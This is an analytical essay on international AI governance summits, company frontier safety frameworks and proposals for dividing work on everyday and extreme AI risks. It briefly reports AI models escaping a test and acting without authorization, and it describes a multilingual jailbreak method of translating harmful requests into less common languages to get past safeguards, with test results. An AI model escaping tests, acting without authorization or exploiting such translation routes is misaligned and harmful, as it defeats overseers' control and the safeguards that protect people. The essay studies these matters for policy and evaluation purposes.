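The first three rows support the view that the text required nothing. However, spending is a fair test of whether a country values the summit only for richer countries, since a poor government may value it and still have nothing to spend. The more than $200 billion of investment that India expects over two years also doesn't show that countries value the summit, because companies are putting the money into data centers and other commercial projects.

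Governments pay for cooperation on AI when they want it enough. Tanner and colleagues describe Pax Silica, an American-led partnership to secure supplies of chips and minerals. In July, the State Department invited proposals under it for agreements worth $1 million to $50 million each. Nobody has announced similar funding for the Commons.

### What governments did at the United Nations

The fourth row comes from the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The New Delhi Declaration did not mention it, though the UN had already scheduled it. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the United Nations, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports that more than 60 ministers attended. The 163 countries make up 84% of the UN's 193 member states, compared with 47% for the 90 countries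 on the New Delhi list. If the number of countries were enough to make a forum legitimate, the UN dialogue would clearly be more legitimate than the New Delhi summit.

The UN had asked for written views beforehand and received more than 1,500 submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This supports the view that the New Delhi text, with its emphasis on adopting AI, reflected what many governments wanted. They asked for much the same thing five months later, in a forum that India did not run and where they had no need to please it.

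It also shows how far a government's priorities can differ from those of people in its country. GSA (2026), an alliance of Global South organizations, told the UN that trustworthiness "cannot be reduced to technical robustness alone" and must include democratic oversight and public accountability. Although groups that send submissions to the UN do not represent whole populations either, the signatures of 90 governments are no substitute for the consent of the people on whom their police and welfare offices use AI.

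The statements in Geneva also help explain why the declaration omits human rights. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement by the Group of 77 and China, a bloc that speaks for most developing countries. Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights either, while the European Union, Australia and Uruguay did. American pressure may have contributed to the omission in New Delhi, but many other governments were evidently also content to leave the subject out.

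Indian minister Kirti Vardhan Singh said in a speech that AI governance must uphold human rights and preserve human oversight, and that the New Delhi summit had reflected these principles, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). But the declaration that India had asked governments to endorse does not mention human rights. Singh also said that the Global South could not take part meaningfully until it closed its "glaring capacity gaps". The report of his speech does not mention the Commons, which is meant to address this problem.

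The United States sent a senior adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth. It therefore joined the discussion but gave it little political weight, which fits its choice in New Delhi to endorse the declaration but not the Commons.

Human rights reappeared in the summary that the Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists respect for human rights, particularly the protection of children, among four areas of "emerging convergence". The ambassadors could include human rights more easily than India could because they were describing a discussion and did not need 90 governments to endorse the wording.

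The UN has not solved the problem of process either. At a meeting the day after the Dialogue, participants told the Global Network Initiative that they could not see how their contributions had shaped the outcome, and they asked for more than "symbolic inclusion". The UN has authorized only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

By September, international discussions had returned to frontier AI. At the UN, Finland and Norway led a push for closer international cooperation, and leaders discussed common safety standards and ways to verify them. Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026) reports that India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, urged countries of the Global South to use the platforms they already had to keep their concerns from being sidelined. India had hosted the largest AI summit yet seven months earlier, but it evidently did not think it had secured the Global South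 a place in these discussions.

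## Whether the wider agenda weakened action on extreme risks

Before the New Delhi summit, some supporters of frontier safety warned that its agenda was too broad. Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, which organizes talks on international AI governance, told Transformer he was worried that "this broadening leads to a dilution of what was started at Bletchley". He thought a host with seven working groups should push one subject, or perhaps two. Transformer itself was more critical, arguing that small groups of countries had won concrete commitments at Bletchley and Seoul, and that the summits had since lost the focus that made those commitments possible.

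"Dilution" can mean that leaders spent less time on extreme risks, that leaders and companies made no new promises about those risks, that the institutions studying them grew weaker, or that companies stopped keeping their earlier promises. One of these can get worse while another improves. Even if all four got worse, the wider agenda may not have been the cause.

### Summit time and new promises

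Nobody seems to have counted the hours that leaders spent on extreme risks at each summit, but counting agenda headings gives a crude substitute. At Bletchley, safety was the whole subject. For Seoul, the law firm Freshfields lists three priorities: safety, innovation and inclusivity. Paris had five workstreams and New Delhi had seven working groups, and one in each set covered safety or trust. By this measure, safety's share fell from 100% to 33%, then 20%, then 14%, and the widening began at Seoul, although Transformer describes safety as the sole focus of the first two summits.

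Agenda headings are a poor guide to how much time participants spent on safety, especially at a summit as large as New Delhi. Brookings reports that Yoshua Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report there, and that several groups discussed how to test models that are too capable for existing benchmarks. Researchers may well have spent more hours on safety in New Delhi than at Bletchley, and ministers and chief executives fewer. The leaders' time matters more to the claim that the wider agenda weakened action on extreme risks, because only they could make commitments for governments and companies. A few months before the summit, the Atlantic Council noted that India's AI safety institute was still missing from the agenda.

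The record on new promises is clearer. At Bletchley, governments and companies agreed that states would test new models before release, as Singh and colleagues recount. At Seoul, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and ministers agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. Neither Paris nor New Delhi produced anything comparable. The work on thresholds seems to have lapsed too, since neither later declaration contains any and companies still set their own. Those who warned that a wider agenda would dilute action on extreme risks were right about new promises, but these had already stopped at the Paris summit, before New Delhi.

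### Whether companies kept the Seoul promises

Transformer's argument depends on the narrow summits having achieved a good deal. The best test is what companies did after Seoul. According to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, they had promised to publish a framework for severe risks by the Paris summit. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI were joining the original sixteen companies.

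By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. Zhang and colleagues count the other eight as having failed to honor their commitment. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists only six companies with no framework because it treats IBM and Samsung separately. IBM had summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR does not include either document among the published policies for severe risks, so eight is the fairer count. The proportion that published is similar without the four late signatories, at 10 of the original 16.

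There seems to be no newer count of all 20. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, covers seven of them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had not, almost sixteen months after the deadline. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers of the riskiest models give a framework to the EU's AI Office. It may therefore have given regulators an unpublished framework, but at Seoul it had promised to publish one.

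At Seoul, companies agreed to do more than publish a framework. In December 2025 METR checked which of the twelve frameworks also included thresholds and conditions for halting work on a model. The table combines METR's results with the Future of Life Institute's finding that four companies had since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

| Step | Companies | Share of the 20 signatories |
|---|---|---|
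| Signed the commitments | 20 | 100% |
| Published a framework for severe risks | 12 | 60% |
| Included thresholds based on capability | 9 | 45% |
| Also included conditions for halting both development and deployment | 6 | 30% |
| Are not among the four that weakened or dropped a pledge to pause | 2 | 10% |

The six companies in the fourth row are Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only G42 and Microsoft remain in the last row, and even that count may be too high, because the institute did not grade either of them. The count in the third row may be slightly too low, because the Seoul text also allows other kinds of threshold. Including those would not change the fourth row, since no other company had conditions for halting both.

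The existing frameworks are also weak. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored the twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic did best with 34%, Cohere did worst with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

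Several companies judge their own risk against what competitors have already released. Suppose two companies each allow themselves to release a model up to 10% riskier than the other's latest. After ten alternating releases, the risk could be about 2.6 times its starting level (1.1¹⁰) without either company breaking its rule.

The low scores are partly a result of the standard. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. SaferAI also graded what companies had written down, so a company with good habits and a vague document would score badly. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts looked at a wider range of evidence and graded the leading companies somewhat more generously. For safety frameworks, it gave Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C−, xAI a D and Mistral an F. Z.ai got a D−, as did Alibaba, which never signed the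 Seoul commitments. The panel attributed both D− grades largely to Chinese regulation.

*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) notes that the institute campaigns against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open models, whose users can add safety controls suited to their needs. That may be a fair objection to Mistral's grade, but it does not explain the missing framework.

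Seoul, one of the narrow summits, still seems to have helped spread frontier safety policies, which a few companies had already adopted. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, before Bletchley. METR's first survey of these policies, in August 2024, covered three, and sixteen months later there were twelve. However, some of the companies that adopted them later may have been preparing for new laws.

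The summits were less successful with China, which was a large part of the problem they were trying to address. Only one Chinese company signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the absence of the others a substantial limitation. Three had signed by February 2025, but none of them had published a safety framework by the end of that year.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, made a domestic pledge to assess their models before release. A July 2025 version of the pledge also covered misuse in "frontier fields". But according to a survey that Zhang and colleagues cite, only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of their risk evaluations.

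### What had changed before New Delhi

Governments renamed several of the institutions they had created at Bletchley and Seoul. During the same months, they also passed rules on extreme risks, though accounts of the summits tend to leave these rules out. The table lists the renamings and the rules in chronological order.

| Date | Event | Bearing on extreme risks |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Donald Trump returns to office in the United States | The government cancels plans for staff of its AI Safety Institute to attend the Paris summit |
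| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit | No new promises on severe risks |
| Days later | Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute | The institute concentrates on risks with security implications |
| June 2025 | The United States turns its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The center puts innovation and national security first |
| July 2025 | The EU's code of practice appears | Signatories agree to prepare for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control |
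| September 2025 | California passes a law on frontier AI, and China updates its AI safety framework | Large developers in California must publish and follow a framework; China adds "prevent loss of control" as a principle |
| December 2025 | The institutes' network becomes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science; New York passes its own law | The network's name loses "safety"; New York will require frameworks from January 2027 |
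| February 2026 | New Delhi summit | No new promises on severe risks |

The New Delhi summit came last, so it cannot have caused most of these changes. India had published its seven themes by late 2025, and its plans might conceivably have influenced the network's new name, but could hardly have influenced what Britain and the United States did that February and June. The Paris summit is not a convincing cause either. A government would probably need more than a few days to rethink an institute's purpose, so Britain had presumably decided before the summit. The change of government in Washington came first and helps explain both the American institute's new purpose and the US refusal to sign in Paris.

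India went further in the same direction. It could have kept the word "safe", which Paris had used, or asked the companies to report on the Seoul commitments in front of the other governments. All seven foreign companies known to have signed the New Delhi pledges had published frameworks, so they would have had little to fear from such a request.

The renamed institutes are also a poor example of dilution, because their focus shifted toward extreme risks. Singh and colleagues write that the institutes now test models for national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas earlier they were also concerned with bias and freedom of speech. The institutes dropped these everyday harms in the same year that the summits were supposedly turning toward them.

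Practical work continued under the new names. In July 2025 the network ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents, which covered cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. Britain became the network's coordinator in December 2025, although Brookings still described the American center as its convener in March 2026. Australia still used the word "safety" for the AI Safety Institute it announced in November 2025, with A$29.9 million over four years.

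The new laws fit even less well with a general decline in action. Under California's law, a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's law allows fines of up to $3 million for a repeated violation. These are small sums for the largest developers, but the Seoul commitments had no penalties. Zhang and colleagues trace the laws partly to the companies' voluntary policies, so an idea that the summits had promoted gained legal force while it was getting less attention at the summits.

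### Whether one worry crowds out another

The dilution claim also assumes that concern for everyday harms leaves less attention for extreme ones. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the reverse assumption behind the critics' distraction charge, that concern for extreme harms leaves less attention for everyday ones.

The researchers ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans beforehand so they could not choose a hypothesis to fit the results. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. The researchers measured how much people worried about each kind of risk. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate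 harms. Overall, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the distraction charge, at least for members of the public who have just read a headline, but weak evidence about dilution. The researchers did not set out to test whether stories about bias or deepfakes make people care less about catastrophe. Such stories may not have that effect if worries simply add up. But even if ministers become more worried about both subjects, summit organizers still have a fixed number of hours to divide between them. An experiment on dilution would need to give officials different briefings and then measure how they divided a real agenda or budget.

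### How extreme risks returned to politics in 2026

Governments were paying little attention to extreme risks at the time of the New Delhi summit, but that attention rose within months, mainly because of what new models could do. This suggests that the summits did not control it. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, in virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. A single run could cost less than $50, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners. By May, Mythos had led the White House to consider an order to vet new models before release, according to The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026).

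The order that followed in June was weaker. It began a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes as voluntary, contested and incomplete. The government could still act forcefully. Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with added safeguards, in June, and within days the Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national-security grounds.

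The companies' public statements on pausing also changed. In February, the month of the New Delhi summit, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited a collective action problem, in which a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful rivals. By the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having an option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. Each made its support conditional on other companies and countries stopping too, under terms that everyone could verify. None defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

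On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test, an example of what worried the signatories.

China's government was also addressing extreme risks. In September, the newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that the country's AI regulator had warned about loss of control and AI's use in biology. That month the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but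 gave no details.

The talks may not lead to much. Asia Society counts nine American agencies and offices with something to contribute, but none clearly in charge of evaluating models, deciding on releases or negotiating with China about risk. China has a similar problem. Still, the two countries that build the most capable models were discussing extreme risks without waiting for the next summit.

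Britain, which started the summit series, also turned to another forum. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he intends to pursue through the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027. Countries would agree on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The proposal is broader than the Bletchley agenda because it includes beneficial use, but its main concern is keeping humans in control.

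### Lost months, or summits that mattered little

On one reading of these events, the summits never mattered much. Governments returned to extreme risks when a model alarmed them, mostly through bilateral talks, national powers and other forums. If so, a narrower summit in New Delhi would have produced another declaration, and Mythos would have had the same effect a few weeks later.

The other reading is that governments lost time. They last made summit promises on severe risks in May 2024, and the United States and China announced their dialogue 28 months later. The first nine of those months would have passed anyway, because the next summit, in Paris, was not until February 2025. The New Delhi summit came twelve months after Paris and seven months before the announcement. A Paris summit focused on severe risks might therefore have brought such talks forward by at most nineteen months, and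 a similar summit in New Delhi by at most seven.

Those are upper limits, since a narrow summit might have failed. If one in New Delhi had had a one-in-five chance of starting the talks, the broad agenda cost an average of

0.2 × 7 = 1.4 months.

At even odds, the expected loss would be 3.5 months. One in five may be too optimistic, because American officials came to New Delhi to reject global governance of AI and did not yet have Mythos as a reason to reconsider. But losing a month or two could matter a lot when a company's government could order a new model off the market in the same month it was released.

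Anthropic's change of policy is the best evidence that the wider agenda led to a missed opportunity on extreme risks. The company said pausing alone was not viable, and organizers expected the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to attend the New Delhi summit that month, along with delegations from the United States and China. They could have used the meeting to discuss what would trigger a joint pause and how to verify it. They might not have agreed, but by the summer all three companies were asking for such an agreement, and its terms were still undefined.

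Some of what the summits set up proved useful later, so the claim that they mattered little is also too strong. The institute that Britain launched at Bletchley was testing Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026 and reported that the model had acted without authorization. The summits' scientific report gave governments a shared account of the evidence. Both had staff and a continuing task, so unlike the shared thresholds that ministers discussed at Seoul, they did not depend on the next host's choice of theme. Nobody seems to have continued the work on thresholds.

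An unnamed governance expert told Transformer before the New Delhi summit that the most important thing was for the summits to continue, so that a forum would exist if something went badly wrong. Events in autumn 2026 partly tested this argument, and the leaders who wanted to act chose other forums. They may still use the 2027 Geneva summit, though Switzerland does not seem to have published an agenda for it. Singh and colleagues suggest that the hosts consider an international body, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, to audit AI models independently for countries that cannot afford to do it themselves. There is no sign that Switzerland has adopted this idea.

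## Whether one programme can serve both aims

Some activities can serve both work on everyday harms and work on catastrophes, although governments still have to decide what to do first. Most arguments about the summits assume that the two kinds of work compete for time and money. Some researchers think the choice between them is largely false, because the same tests, incident reports and trained staff can serve both aims.

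### One test with two uses

A joint exercise run by the network of safety institutes is a good example. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the exercise, which involved government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. It aimed to measure how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The testers put more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. An AI model scored the answers and human annotators checked the scores. In Kiswahili, results for the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points, and the models sometimes gave part of the harmful instructions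 even when they added a disclaimer.

Both of the clinic's testers could use this result. The one who visits the clinic learns that Kiswahili speakers may get weaker protection than English speakers, and the one who worries about pathogens learns that an attacker anywhere might get past a model's safeguards by translating a request into Kiswahili. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) extends this idea to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It warns that safety training can be less effective when people use a less common language, mix languages in one prompt or write in an unusual script.

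Such tests can require little time or equipment. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes one that took about two hours on one consumer computer. Researchers machine-translated 75 harmful requests from a standard set into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. They gave the English and translated versions to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, and had a second model judge the answers. None of the 75 answers in English was unsafe, but 35 of the 375 in the other languages were (9.3%). The sample is small, so zero failures in 75 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%. The judge was also a very small model and may make more mistakes in Yoruba than in English.

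The two testers might still disagree about what to fix. Suppose a model's safeguards fail on 2% of harmful requests in a language with 100 million speakers, and on 30% in a language with 50,000. The developer has time to improve the safeguards in only one language.

| | Failure rate, weighted by number of speakers | Failure rate in the weaker language |
|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 2.01% | 30% |
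| Large language improved from 2% to 1% | 1.01% | 30% |
| Small language improved from 30% to 2% | 2.00% | 2% |

Improving safeguards in the more widely spoken language halves the failures that ordinary speakers meet, but an attacker can still use a translation program to exploit the smaller language. Improving safeguards in the smaller language removes the attacker's best route but makes almost no difference to the average speaker. The exercise also measured only how well safeguards work, not whether a chatbot's medical advice is right.

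Incident reporting could also serve both aims. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, proposes an AI version of aviation's confidential database of near misses, with shared categories for their causes. One office could record both a chatbot recommending the wrong dose of a drug and a model breaking into a computer system, and its staff might trace both to the same cause, such as a test that did not resemble real use. Segun and colleagues found no dedicated AI safety institute in Africa in 2025, but they note that the continent has computer incident response teams, which could take on this work. Confidentiality encourages engineers to admit mistakes, but it does not help a harmed patient find out what went wrong, so victims would need a separate right to information.

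Joint tests can also train evaluators, but how much they learn depends on the work they do. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies Kenya's part in the multilingual exercise as "extractive collaboration". The institutes discussed the categories of harm together, but Singapore ran the tests on its own platform, wrote the guide for annotators and led the analysis. Kenyan staff marked the Kiswahili answers, wrote the section about them and were credited as co-authors. They did not choose the models or define the measures, and there is no record that they had a right to repeat the test. Marking answers is a useful skill for either aim, but to decide which aim comes first, Kenya would also need people who can design a test and get access to a model.

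### What safety researchers already study

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, make a more general case that safety research already covers immediate problems as well as extreme ones. They reviewed the literature in four steps:

1. They searched two academic indexes, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" and a term for some stage in a system's life. The search ended on 1 November 2023 and produced 2,666 papers.
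2. They started from 11 influential papers and followed citations to find 117 more, partly to catch important work outside peer-reviewed journals.
3. They screened titles and abstracts and then read full texts. They dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give the need for safe AI as a motive, or applied to only one field. This left 383 of the 2,783 papers, or 14%.
4. They added keywords to each paper and sorted the papers by the risks they addressed and the remedies they proposed.

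The 383 papers in the review covered eight types of risk. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, as when a program misclassifies an image because of a small distortion. Others dealt with systems that nobody can properly monitor, attacks on models, and agents that try dangerous actions while learning. The smallest group, on undesirable behavior, included the few papers that directly discussed existential risk. Kasirzadeh later wrote that about two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested a concrete remedy.

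They conclude from this that AI safety continues the work of older fields such as aviation safety. They think equating AI safety with preventing extinction excludes researchers who have other motives, and may turn people who doubt the extinction scenarios against safety measures in general. They still consider existential risk a legitimate subject for research and policy.

The review is good evidence that most published safety research is not about extinction, but weaker evidence that one programme can serve both sides in the summit dispute. The proportions in the 383 papers partly reflect how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched. A search for "robust" was bound to find many papers on noisy data, and the search terms did not include fairness, discrimination or authenticity. Dropping papers about a single field may have removed studies of topics such as medical chatbots. As the two researchers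 acknowledge, the review also missed many preprints and left out the online forums where some communities discuss AI safety.

A later study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), fills some of these gaps by comparing the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers on AI ethics with those of 1,780 on AI safety. Researchers in both fields studied opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, but often asked different questions about them. Ethics researchers wanted explanations that a rejected loan applicant could act on. Safety researchers wanted to understand a model's internal workings well enough to monitor and control it, and a method that achieves this may be useless to the applicant.

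Some subjects appeared almost entirely in one field. Ethics papers covered people's lack of recourse against automated decisions, while safety papers covered outsiders tampering with the reward signals that guide an AI agent. The two fields' language has become more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. AI writing tools that make all papers sound alike may explain part of this change.

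Even if the two fields used exactly the same methods, a programme serving both would still have to decide how to divide its resources between them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves describe the fields as competing for scarce attention and funding.

Kasirzadeh's answer is partly that visible short-term benefits can build political support for long-term work on existential risk. This is plausible, though a government could just as easily take credit for those benefits and stop there. She answers the objection that today's remedies will not work on a superintelligent system by arguing that aviation safety also developed step by step, over decades of learning from failures. That reply is weakest for the disasters that most worry supporters of frontier safety, because people may not get a chance to learn from the first one.

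### Catastrophes that build up slowly

The overlap would be much greater if everyday harms could add up to a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI might lead to human extinction or a collapse from which civilization cannot recover. In a *decisive* catastrophe, an extremely capable system causes an abrupt disaster. In an *accumulative* one, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes the collapse.

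Kasirzadeh illustrates the second path with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Criminals also control many poorly protected household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, and riots break out among people who no longer trust official information. Governments are too occupied with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

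The story links the two agendas because the damage from an attack depends partly on the condition of the society it hits. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of an attack that blacks out a continent. In a healthy society, one such attack in 100 leads to permanent collapse, while in a weakened society five in 100 do. The annual chance of collapse is

0.02 × 0.01 = 0.02% in the healthy society, and 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% in the weakened one.

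Halving the chance of an attack would lower the weakened society's risk to 0.05%, while restoring its institutions instead would lower it to 0.02%. With these invented figures, work on fraud, false information and unemployment would reduce the risk of catastrophe more than work on preventing an attack.

Real figures do not exist, and Kasirzadeh accepts that accumulating risks are difficult to model. Critics might object that past societies have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But the pandemic is also evidence for the critics, since the world recovered from it.

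The idea supports only some of the harm-centered agenda. Kasirzadeh notes that not all social risks have existential implications. A program that wrongly rejects loan applicants from one caste does them a serious injustice, but it may have no effect on whether a country survives a blackout. A government that cared about everyday harms only as steps toward collapse would neglect those applicants. The country would also still need people to test whether models can carry out huge cyberattacks, because the collapse in her story begins with one.

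Kasirzadeh proposes different institutions for the two paths. Central bodies would monitor the development of advanced AI and coordinate emergency responses, much as in nuclear arms control. A wider network of regulators would watch individual sectors and share warnings, as financial regulators do when they look for weaknesses that could spread between banks. The two would work together, but each would need its own staff and expertise.

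### Open weights, small budgets and secret results

Some measures help one aim but hinder the other, most clearly the release of model weights. With open weights, a clinic can run a chatbot on its own computer when the internet fails, and a local university can retrain it on medical questions in Odia. Researchers can also test the model without asking the company's permission, as the team with the consumer computer did. Kenya could download the models to repeat the multilingual exercise.

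The developer loses control for the same reasons. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot see what they do with it or cut off their access. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found this difference in the literature too. Ethics papers discuss open weights mainly as a matter of governance and accountability, while safety papers discuss how people might misuse them.

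One compromise would be to release weights only for models below a threshold for dangerous capability. This would work well for a small model that is good at medical advice and poor at virology. It would work less well when the same ability can be used for both care and harm, because a model that understands infectious disease better may be more helpful to both a nurse and an attacker. Clinics that depend on open models would then have to use weaker ones or pay a foreign company for access to a better one. Safety researchers cannot solve this problem by showing that the two fields use similar methods.

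Small budgets create another conflict. A new institute might have ten evaluators, three of whom spend the year testing safeguards in local languages. Their work serves both aims, but the director has to assign the other seven. Checking a model's medical advice requires doctors and people who know the local languages, while testing whether it helps with pathogens requires virologists and secure facilities. Seven people trying to do both might do neither well.

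The director could reasonably put local harms first. The British institute already tests frontier models, and no foreign institute is likely to check whether a chatbot understands how women in one district describe labor pains. But this choice works only if countries with larger institutes share their findings on dangerous capabilities.

There are good reasons not to share all safety findings. A detailed report on how a model helped with a weapon could help someone make one, and would reveal to rival states what the model can do. In an interview with Transformer, Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative asked what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country on the opposite side of AI development. She also thought it made no sense to discuss a new model's signs of "rogue behavior" with every country.

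The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each government had an independent 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 15% with 16 governments and 63% with 100. But for tests of everyday harms, wide publication is usually an advantage. A ministry about to buy a medical chatbot, for example, needs to know the chatbot's error rate in Odia.

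Institutes could share a conclusion without the method, for example by announcing that a model needs stronger safeguards before anyone uses it. Governments would then have to trust the institute, since they could not check its work. The Future of Life Institute wants countries to depend less on foreign assessments because it believes such dependence limits their strategic autonomy.

### Two tracks

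Velasco and colleagues' memo offers the best-developed proposal for dividing the work, a two-track summit. Track 1 would deal with advanced AI and produce the political declarations. Track 2 would bring together a broader set of countries to discuss how AI can serve the public interest. The memo lists these potential members for Track 1: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. The leading AI companies might join only as observers.

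Velasco and colleagues give practical reasons for this. A small group can reach agreements more easily, and countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that discuss AI more broadly. The model also has a precedent at Bletchley, where all the invited countries could attend the first day but only some joined the leaders' session on the second.

The list includes no country from Africa or Latin America. It leaves out 13 of the 28 countries that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Kenya belongs to the institutes' network and worked on the multilingual exercise. Switzerland, which will host the 2027 summit, is also missing. It would not have been eligible to host, because only Track 1 members could bid.

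People in the excluded countries would bear risks they had no part in choosing. If Track 1 members accepted a weak safeguard against biological misuse, a resulting pandemic would reach Nairobi as well as London, and Kenya's hospitals might have fewer resources to respond. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that a selective group would probably lose legitimacy. They want the membership criteria reviewed periodically, but the criteria they suggest favor countries that are already ahead and do not include exposure to harm.

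Track 1 members would also have considerable power over Track 2. They would choose the summit hosts, who set the Track 2 agenda, and their steering committee could propose which other countries to invite. A Track 2 about public benefits might leave out everyday harms altogether, much as the New Delhi Declaration did when governments wrote mainly about adoption. Neither track might then cover wrongful welfare decisions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn about this kind of arrangement in research, where separate panels can make two fields look united while neither panel addresses the problems that belong to both.

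### Other ways to divide the work

Other proposals give countries outside the leading group more to do, or more to bargain with.

| Proposal | Who would deal with extreme risks | What other countries would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Velasco and colleagues' two tracks | About 16 members, with leading companies | A forum on AI in the public interest |
| Future of Life Institute's joint evaluation | Leading countries together with states of the Global South | Skills, access and a share in the assessments |
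| Belfield's international agency | An agency that develops safeguards and monitors compliance | Research, benefits and access to advanced chips |
| Summits and UN | The summits | A UN forum open to every member state |

The Future of Life Institute's plan answers the main objection to the two tracks by having countries that bear the risks help assess them. Every government, even one without a safety institute, would name an AI safety contact to receive warnings. Countries would also build the ability to audit AI systems used within their borders, including those developed abroad. They would negotiate payment and technology transfer in return for the languages and data they now give away. Kenya would have needed such terms to get more from the multilingual exercise.

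Poorer countries would have some bargaining power if they acted together. India alone has 900 million consumers, according to the institute. A group of large markets could demand safety documents and tests before companies release a model there. A small country that made the same demand alone might lose access to the model.

This plan does not solve the problem of secrecy. The institute admits that political divisions are an obstacle to full sharing of data and models. It wants researchers at a proposed international facility modeled on CERN to have the capacity to evaluate safety before they get access to computing power and models, and it wants strict physical and digital security. These precautions are sensible, but the countries with the least capacity would wait longest for access. In the meantime, they could take part in work that needs less secrecy, such as testing safeguards in their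 own languages.

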